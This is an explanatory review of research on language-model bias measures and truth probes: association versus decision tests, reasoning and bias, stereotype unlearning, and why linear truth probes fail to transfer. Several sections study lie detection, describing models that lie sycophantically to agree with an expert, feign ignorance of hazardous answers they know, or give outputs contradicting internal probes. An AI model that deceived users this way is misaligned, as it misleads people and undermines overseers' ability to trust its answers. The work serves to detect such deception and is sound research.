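Bai and colleagues closely matched the content of the decision task to that of the association task. After the Julia and Ben list, the model invents a profile of each and recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. To link the two measures, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If the chance of a discriminatory decision were 50% with an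 unbiased list, it would be 73% with a fully stereotyped one.

This matching is strong, perhaps too strong. GPT-4's own word list was in its context when it made the decision, so some of the agreement could come from staying consistent with that list. The decision also resembles the association test. In one example, GPT-4 has to choose which of two preschoolers, one Black and one White, should draw "painful" and which "joyful", which is almost another item from the list. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance may limit how far the result applies to real decisions.

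The conflict with the surname study now looks less serious. Abdullah X's models scored one person at a time on four kinds of evidence, while GPT-4 had to choose between two people it had just made up, with no evidence about who was better suited. Bai and colleagues tested part of this difference by asking GPT-4 for a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time, and its answers were less biased. It endorsed women studying science 91% of the time and women studying humanities 100% of the time, a much smaller gap than in the forced choice, so the amount of bias depended on how the decision was framed. Nobody has yet added real evidence to the forced choice or removed it from the surname profiles.

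Bai and colleagues also ran an embedding association test using the same prompts as sentence templates. It correlated with GPT-4's word association scores at 0.36 across prompts, and at 0.72 after they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. Because GPT-4's activations are not public, the embeddings came from two other OpenAI models, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large. The correlation may therefore reflect stereotypes that all three models learned from similar text. When the researchers repeated the comparison within one open model, Llama3-Chat-8B, the two measures agreed for averages but not for individual prompts.

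### Forty occupations in four settings

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether a short, artificial test predicts bias in the kind of text people request. The short test gives a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probability of a male next word ("he", "his") with that of a female one. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a description of an accountant as a typical user of a product, and a short paragraph about an accountant for people learning English. For these tasks, the researchers counted how often the accountant was a man.

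The short test and the three realistic tasks used the same 40 occupations and the same three formulas. One formula measures the distance from an even split between the sexes, one the overall tilt towards men, and one the tendency to follow stereotypes. The comparison used all four tests on seven models (three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM). Each formula gave one rank correlation between the short test and each realistic task. The nine correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12.

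With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so none of the nine correlations is significant on its own. Lum and colleagues also compared which model was least biased on the short test and on each realistic task. The two never matched in nine comparisons, but nine independent random picks from seven models would all miss about a quarter of the time.

In the more informative comparison, between pairs of realistic tasks, the rank correlations averaged over the three formulas were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. Bias in a bedtime story predicted bias in a learning exercise no better than bias in the artificial fragment did. The realistic tasks used the same occupations and formulas and all produced long text, so the main difference between them was the prompt. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the low correlations, because each model wrote at least 1,200 texts per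 task, which puts the standard error for overall tilt at no more than 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A large interaction between model and input set would produce this pattern. One behavioural measure correlates with another at only about 0.1 here, so a correlation of 0.1 between an internal measure and the bedtime stories would not be enough to show that representations and behaviour diverge in these models. The size of the interaction in current models is uncertain, because the number of models is still small and they are older than those in the surname study.

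### The same prompts with reasoning switched on

Many chat models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the word association test of Bai and colleagues to four families of models, with reasoning and without, using 15 of the stereotypes:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
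|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Only the Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rows isolate the effect of reasoning, because Apsel and Jones switched it on and off in the same model. The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, and for Llama they changed the prompt by adding an instruction to think step by step.

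With reasoning on, Claude's behavioural score drops from 0.589 to 0.181 on the same word lists, so a different choice of test items can't explain the change. Claude also goes from the most biased of the four models to the second least biased. An auditor who ran the association test in one mode and a decision task in the other could find a gap between the two measures that came entirely from the reasoning setting.

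However, a model that reasons before answering also takes its own reasoning as input, so its final answer depends on text that is absent when it answers without reasoning. Apsel and Jones suggest that this text may bring in values the model learned during training, either by guiding the answer from the start or by suppressing a biased first response. They leave analysis of the reasoning text to future work.

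They did rule out the simpler explanation that reasoning weakens word associations in general. Some neutral words, such as "cause", tend to appear near negative words like "damage", while others, such as "restore", tend to appear near positive words like "health". When asked directly, the models rated the two kinds of word as about equally positive, but in the association test they still paired the first kind with negative words and the second with positive words. Reasoning did not reduce this effect in any of the four model families. Reasoning seems instead to weaken associations that training has marked as socially unacceptable, and only in some models.

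### Removing a stereotype before the decision

A correlation across models can't show whether an association causes biased decisions. To test this, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, changed the association and measured the effect on the models' decisions. They trained three open models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers, and penalised the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. Without that penalty, two of the models chose the anti-stereotypical answer almost every time.

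The average difference between the two answers fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi. Arzaghi and colleagues then used each model to predict income, employment or credit risk from rows of personal data written out as text ("sex is Male, age is 31"). The loan questions and the data rows have little in common apart from gender and money.

In one setting, they fine-tuned the model itself as the classifier. Across three fairness measures, three datasets and three models, the version that had unlearned the stereotypes did better in 23 of 27 comparisons. In the other setting, a simple classifier used the model's embeddings, and the published table shows improvements in 24 of 27. Six of the seven exceptions came from German Credit, a small dataset. In one large exception, with Llama as the classifier, the gap in error rates between men and women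 rose from 0.130 to 0.240.

So an intervention on one set of inputs can carry over to decisions on very different ones, which makes it unlikely that the two kinds of bias are simply unrelated. But the effects were mostly small. For the fine-tuned classifiers on the income data, the difference in how often men and women received a positive prediction fell by only 2% to 3%, after the stereotype gap had fallen by 85% or more. The datasets contain gender disparities of their own, and a classifier that learns from them will reproduce much of the difference whatever bias it started with. The main comparison is also with a model that had no extra training. Adding a version trained on unrelated questions would show how much of the change comes from extra training of any kind.

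Like Bai and colleagues' word lists, the loan questions measure what the model says, so the improvement links one behavioural measure to another.

### Where this leaves the input explanation

Whether two measures shared inputs did not determine whether they agreed. The strongest correlations, −0.84 and −0.87, came from measures taken on unrelated texts, and some of the weakest came from tasks that shared all 40 occupations. The first case differed in that the researchers had deliberately made their models very different. Ordinary chat models differ less, and Lum and colleagues' results suggest that a new prompt is enough to change how they rank. A low correlation between an association test and a decision task is therefore weak evidence about whether the two measure different things.

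The near-zero surname effects and Claude's lower score with reasoning don't depend on a correlation across models. Claude's scores with and without reasoning came from the same prompts, but the surname result still mixes a change of text with a change of question. A study that asked both questions about the same profiles could separate the two changes cheaply, since the original study cost about seven dollars.

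There is much less evidence about representations. Only Jeliński and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues in their Llama analysis, compared a chat model's internal states with its own outputs. Jeliński and colleagues used different texts and found that the two measures agreed, possibly because refusal affected both. Bai and colleagues found that the measures did not agree prompt by prompt. The measures may really diverge, or scores from single prompts may just be too noisy to correlate.

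## Why do truthfulness probes fail on new kinds of statement?

Researchers have studied the activations of chat models in detail for truthfulness, but not for bias. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) searched, without using labels, for a direction in activation space that separates true inputs from false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes on labelled statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and concluded that large models represent truth linearly, meaning that one direction is enough to tell the true statements from the false ones. This result raised the hope that a probe could catch falsehoods on subjects absent from its training data.

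In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the method of Burns and colleagues and a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to detect false statements. They wrote that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), surveying earlier results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, report that adding "not" to the statements lowered the neural network's accuracy by roughly 20%. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (late 2026) still describes transfer between datasets as challenging.

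Like the auditor's biography probe, a truth probe that transfers badly can disagree with a model's answers even on the same questions.

### Three explanations for one failure

A probe can fail on new statements because it learned a direction that correlates with truth only in its training set. The model may instead represent truth along several directions, for example one for geography and another for arithmetic, so that a probe trained on geography fails on arithmetic. Or the model may represent the new statements poorly, so that true and false ones produce activations too similar for any probe to separate.

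To detect a degraded representation, researchers can train a new probe on the new statements. Let $A(P \to Q)$ be the AUROC of a probe trained on input set $P$ and tested on input set $Q$. The drop that the old probe suffers then splits in two:

$$A(P \to P) - A(P \to Q) = [A(P \to P) - A(Q \to Q)] + [A(Q \to Q) - A(P \to Q)]$$

The first bracket is the loss of separability, meaning how much worse a probe does on the new statements even after training on them. The second is the transfer loss, which comes from training on different statements.

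Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report a case with both lost separability and transfer loss. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", was almost perfect on them but scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A new probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. So of the total drop of about 0.43, roughly 0.18 is lost separability and 0.25 is transfer loss. For equations with three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", separability nearly disappeared. When the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on such equations scored only 0.59. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that length contributed.

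A new probe would succeed whether the old one had learned the wrong direction or the model had several truth directions, so retraining can't distinguish these explanations. To tell them apart, we would need to examine the directions themselves.

### What goes wrong with "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, also started from the failure on negated statements. Their explanation, as Poulis and colleagues describe it, is that truth occupies two directions. One, $t_G$, separates true from false in any statement. The other, $t_P$, separates them in affirmative statements and does the opposite in negated ones. In simplified form, the activation is

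$$h = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P + \text{everything else}$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In affirmative statements the two directions always occur together, so a simple probe trained on those learns their sum, $t_G + t_P$. If the two are at right angles, the probe's score for a negated statement is

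$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot \tau\,(t_G - t_P) = \tau\,(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2)$$

The probe therefore transfers if the general component is stronger, drops to chance if the two are equally strong, and ranks false statements above true ones if the polarity component is stronger.

Poulis and colleagues found all three situations at different depths of one model. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 0.1. Probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, the two directions accounted for about 0.33 each. In the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction, and the probes transferred well. A researcher who probed only one layer could therefore report that the truth direction fails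 completely on negation or that it doesn't fail at all, depending on the layer.

Some early probes seem to have relied on little more than word patterns. Garg trained a text-only classifier on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements with "smaller than". Its accuracy was 0%, because replacing "larger" with "smaller" makes every true comparison false. The published probe for a 13-billion-parameter model scored 7% on the same test, nearly as low as the text-only classifier. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%.

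Larger models also did better in Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as animals, cities and inventors, and tested them on negated versions of the same facts:

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
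| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes, and that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, even 0.51. They also used only one layer per model. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced, so a deeper layer might have done better.

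Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), by contrast, trained new probes on negated statements in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* and found no loss of AUROC, so they attribute the failure to the trained probe and not to the representation. The two results are compatible because the activations do contain the information about negated statements, but in smaller models or shallower layers it lies partly along a different direction, which training on affirmative statements alone can't reveal.

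However, a probe retrained on the new kind of statement isn't always the best one. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues' probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. The transfer loss can therefore be negative, presumably because simple statements can provide cleaner training examples.

### Seven tasks, seven directions?

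Azizian and colleagues argue that a model has several truth directions. They trained probes on seven tasks (four sets of general questions, one of biology questions and two of mathematical problems). The labels recorded whether the model's own answer was correct, rather than whether a given statement was true. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes for two sets of trivia-style questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. Most other pairs had a similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly.

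Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the 3,584 activation coordinates as possible. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the coordinates overlapped. Three alternatives did substantially worse than a probe trained on the target task: a probe trained on the other six tasks, the best weighted combination of the six separate probes, and a more complex classifier that could choose among 16 small networks for each input. They conclude that models have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled.

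The geometric evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.017, so a cosine of 0.3 is far from orthogonal. Sparse probes also exaggerate differences, because training may give weight to different coordinates for different tasks even when those coordinates carry the same information. The cosines predicted the loss in transfer only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59. The failure of the probe trained on six other tasks is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on a particular measure of similarity.

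### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models have general truth directions, specific ones, and some that cover several domains but not all. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write true and false statements of four types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). For a fifth type, ethical truth, they adapted an existing dataset of short descriptions of actions.

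They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU and took its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, this time with the biography of an expert who states an answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted that as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest counterpart that has the same question and biography, but in which the expert states the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

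The first answer is an imperfect measure of belief. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changed its answer on only 8.5% of questions, mostly those where it was less confident, and it may have honestly changed its mind when it deferred to a professor of physics on a hard physics question. To reduce this problem, Ying and colleagues kept only questions where the model gave its first answer a probability above 0.5. Results were similar when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. *Did you lie?* (2026) shows that the problem is common, since many models trained to lie did not verifiably hold the belief they were supposed to be hiding.

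The second dataset, for expectation-inverted lying, puts true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label the *true* statements as lies.

They trained probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested each one on every dataset:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
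|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | The same dataset, held-out items | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | close to that of the best single probe |

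The AUROC of 0.28 results partly from the labels. True statements count as lies in that dataset, so a probe that learned literal truth from it would rank the five truth types backwards. With its sign reversed, this probe would score 0.72, so it detects literal truth moderately well. The sycophancy labels are not reversed in this way, and when Ying and colleagues kept only correct first answers, every lie was also a false answer.

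The sycophantic lies differ from the other statements in format. The five truth types consist mostly of single sentences that follow the request "Please tell me a fact", while a sycophantic lie is a multiple-choice answer that follows a biography and a question. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used identical templates for sycophancy and lying and found more overlap between them. In Gemma, transfer reached 0.83 when the probe could use only the directions shared by both tasks. The paper attributes the weak transfer in Ying and colleagues' study to probes that also picked up task-specific features.

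The model's training also matters, so format can't be the whole explanation. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they were made from, which were trained only to predict text. Probes for the other truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The formats differ for base models too, so something about chat training seems to make models represent sycophancy less like other kinds of truth. But in Qwen models, this effect appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly.

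### Why an ordinary cosine misleads

Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, whether the probes transferred well or badly. They replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions of the two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. It describes how much the activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Replacing $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary cosine.

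A probe's score for an activation $x$ is $w \cdot x$ plus a constant. The numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the cosine is the Pearson correlation between the scores.

A two-dimensional example shows how much this can differ from the ordinary cosine. Let probe A be (1, 1) and probe B be (1, −1). They are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Now test both on four statements:

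| Statement | Activation | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| True | (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| False | (−3, 1) | −2 | −4 |
| False | (−3, −1) | −4 | −2 |

Both probes rank every true statement above every false one. The variance is 9 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, so the Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The cosine is high even though the probes' weights on the second dimension have opposite signs, because the activations vary much less along that dimension.

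Suppose another dataset has true statements at (1, −3) and (−1, −3), and false ones at (1, 3) and (−1, 3). Probe B still ranks every true statement above every false one, but probe A now does the opposite. The variances of the two coordinates have swapped, so the Mahalanobis cosine is −0.8, while the ordinary cosine is still 0. Whether two probes agree therefore depends on the texts as well as the probes.

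Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. In Ying and colleagues' data, most of the variation lies in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The ordinary cosine gives the other dimensions just as much weight, although differences there barely affect the scores. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted the AUROC after transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

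The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. Suppose researchers fit probe B to the test data by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that gives $w_B = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the average true and the average false activation. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}}$$

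The first factor is the distance between probe A's average scores for true and for false statements, in standard deviations of its scores. This effect size largely determines probe A's AUROC. The second factor is the same for every probe tested on that dataset. In this case the Mahalanobis cosine is mainly another measure of transfer, not an independent predictor of it. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression for their main probes, so the identity doesn't hold exactly for those probes.

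The measure also needs labelled test data to train probe B, so it can't predict how a probe will do on a kind of lie that nobody has examples of. It is more useful for diagnosis, where it shows that low ordinary cosines, like those of Azizian and colleagues, are poor evidence that a model has separate truth directions.

### One general direction or a sum of specific ones?

The probe trained on all datasets could succeed by combining separate directions for different kinds of truth, although Ying and colleagues interpret its success as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that training on one dataset fails to find it. Suppose factual truth changes only the first coordinate of an activation, and sycophantic lying changes only the second. A probe along (1, 0) is then at chance on sycophancy and a probe along (0, 1) is at chance on facts, but a probe along (1, 1) works on both,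 even though the two kinds of truth share no direction.

Azizian and colleagues' results look like this example. Their probe trained on all seven tasks together did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction only by what it can predict, so they would count (1, 1) as general. Catching a new kind of lie requires more than such a direction, because a sum contains nothing about domains that weren't in its training data.

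A better test is to leave the target domain out of training. Azizian and colleagues did this and found a large drop in performance on every task. Ying and colleagues included sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies in their joint probe's training data, and they warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each trained on all the datasets but one, averaged an AUROC of about 0.92 on the dataset left out, excluding one difficult dataset.

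In that difficult dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, so a detector can seem to recognise these lies when it is responding only to their wording. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." The directions they had built from the model's role-play of honest and deceptive characters did no better on these replies than random directions could.

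They then built another direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated the lies from the identically worded honest replies on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. Some models' activations therefore differed between a lie and an honest answer even when the wording was the same, although the questions before the replies differed too.

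Ying and colleagues also looked for general and specific directions by erasure. They trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing the shared directions, they trained probes on single domains, which still did well on their own domain but mostly dropped to chance on the others.

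In a further experiment, the researchers removed everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked on their own data, but some no longer worked on other domains where they had worked before. This suggests that some directions can be used to detect truth in several domains, but not in all of them.

A direction that predicts truth in only one dataset could also reflect a quirk of that dataset. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a language model wrote most of their statements and may have introduced spurious features. A text-only baseline on the same statements would show how well the wording alone predicts whether a statement is true.

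Their steering experiment is some evidence against the quirk explanation. They added the directions to Llama-8B's activations and measured the change in the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one on 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one by about 1.05. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, which multiplies the odds by 0.93. Domain-specific directions therefore have a small effect on what the model answers, while the general one seems useful at best for monitoring. But the questions tested only factual knowledge, which favours directions trained on facts. The sycophancy direction, although domain-specific, reduced the difference even more than the general direction did.

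### Retraining on altered statements

Haller and colleagues tested whether probes can still separate true statements from false ones when the statements look unfamiliar. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them like the speech of Yoda in *Star Wars*. They trained and tested a new probe on each altered version, across ten models.

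They measured how unfamiliar a statement was to a model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of its tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. For each readout, they fitted a straight line to AUROC against perplexity. A slope of zero would mean that true and false statements stay equally separable however unfamiliar the text becomes.

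Haller and colleagues tested two kinds of probe, one linear and one a small neural network, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with simple statements. Both started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 and declined with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46. They also asked the model whether each statement was correct and used the probability of that answer as a score. This score started equally high and declined with a slope of −0.64. All three readouts used the same statements, so a mismatch between input sets can't explain why they all declined.

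The difference between −0.64 and the other two slopes is only 1.5 to 1.8 times its standard error, if the errors are independent. The order of the slopes isn't stable either. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the slope was −0.37 for the model's answers but −1.53 and −0.98 for the probes. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but one of them is −5.30, and an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1. The slopes therefore show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

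They attribute the decline to shallow knowledge that depends on how closely a statement resembles the training data, but part of the decline may have simpler causes. They chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and used it for the altered ones too, although Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes separable at different depths for different tasks. Typos and machine translation can also destroy information, since a misspelt name may no longer identify a person or place. Translation reduced AUROC without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as they measure it, doesn't explain every failure.

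Probes can also perform poorly on ordinary sentences. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) trained and tested Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe on statements that a language model had written from trivia questions. The probe's accuracy remained too low for practical use.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Haller and colleagues measured only the loss of separability, the first bracket in the split above, and found that it was large. In Ying and colleagues' study, a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored above 0.95 on them, so almost all of the drop to 0.55 was transfer loss. The results don't conflict, because Haller and colleagues damaged the surface of the text, while Ying and colleagues used fluent English and changed the kind of truth or lie.

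The conclusions conflict. Haller and colleagues write that probes failed to generalise in earlier work because the representations are brittle. That can't be right for sycophancy, where the representation separates lies from honest answers almost perfectly, and their own result for negation is also a counterexample. Ying and colleagues' joint probe doesn't address misspelt statements, because training on more domains can't restore information that the activations have lost.

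A retrained probe can use any feature that predicts the labels in the new data, so a score of 0.95 on sycophantic lies doesn't prove that the probe detects truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends testing one fixed direction under all conditions and reporting its score beside those of the retrained probes before concluding that a representation has changed. Researchers who compare a probe with a model's answers on new questions also need both scores.

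## Do models know more than they say when both are measured on the same questions?

A probe usually identifies correct answers more reliably than the model's own output does, even when researchers test both on the same questions. Many papers describe this as a model knowing more than it says. The questions can't explain this gap, but other differences between the two measurements might. The probe has usually learned from labelled examples and the model has not, and the two may use different prompts. In studies that correct for these differences, most of the gap disappears but a small part remains.

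### Asking a model and probing it

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared querying and probing on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both old and small by current standards. They used general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and factual assertions (CREAK). To query a model, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. To probe it, they trained a linear classifier on its final-layer activations for question-answer pairs, using labels from each dataset's training split. On whether Sting is a police officer, for example, the model gave "yes" the higher probability, but the probe favoured "no".

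| Accuracy (%) | GPT2-XL, query | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, query | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Earlier papers had compared such mismatches to deception. Liu and colleagues defined three kinds of mismatch, based on the confidence of both the probe and the query. In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the query does better on others. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because they don't mean to attribute intention to the model.

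Most mismatches between the query and the probe were confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and when only one of the two was right, it was the query nearly as often as the probe. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probes also made many errors there. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5% accuracy for GPT-J on SciQ, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone, so the output contained information that the probe had missed.

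Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration. A readout is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while GPT-J's own probabilities were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

They also point out that this is unsurprising, since the probes had many labelled examples and the models had none. As a check, they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs. Its answers were then 6.9% more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, while the probe stayed 1.7% ahead on BoolQ. So the probe lost its lead on CREAK, where "deception" had seemed most common. But fine-tuning changes the whole model, and may help it more than the labels helped the probe.

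### How labels alone can create a gap

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has to answer "yes" or "no" to eight statements, and its score for each is the log-odds of "yes". The four true statements score 3.1, 2.7, 2.4 and 1.6, and the four false ones score 1.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3. All the scores are above zero, so the model answers "yes" every time and gets half of them right.

A classifier whose only input is this score learns from labelled examples to put the cut-off at about 2.1, and it gets seven of the eight right. Its accuracy is 37.5 percentage points higher than the model's, though it uses nothing from inside the model.

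AUROC ignores the cut-off, so it removes this particular advantage. It is 15/16, or 0.94, for both the model's output and the classifier.

But labels can also teach a classifier which words tend to go with which answer, and AUROC doesn't correct for that. *Structured but Silent* (2026) shows how large this effect can be for a property other than truth, namely which capabilities a request calls for. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified 94.0% of requests correctly, and the model, after seeing four examples, got 68.0%. A classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, but given only short word sequences from the requests, reached 86.0%. So 18 of the 26 points between probe and model can be gained without access to the model. The other 8 may require that access, since on requests with deliberately misleading wording the probe scored 60.5% and the best text-only classifier 38.6%.

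### Ranking the same candidate answers

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) reports that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one. A probe could pick out the right answer in such cases. The paper also reports that probes for detecting errors did not generalise across datasets.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a definition that researchers can test. They measure knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers to one question. If $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ to question $q$, the score of method $S$ is

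$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\bigr]$$

The bracket is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so $K$ is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question. An external method may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal method may use its activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method has a higher average $K$ than every external method.

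Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on who is married to whom, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and added the reference answer if it never came up. Another language model then labelled every answer as right or wrong.

They scored the candidates with a linear probe and three external methods. Two were the probability of generating the answer, with and without a correction for length. The third, called P(True), shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct. When they asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, some candidates confused it with a BMW engine also called B58:

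| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gekhman and colleagues define full knowledge as getting the order right, so the probe's perfect ranking of the six candidates qualifies. But the probe gives even the best answer a probability below 0.5, so it would have rejected all six if used as a true-or-false classifier.

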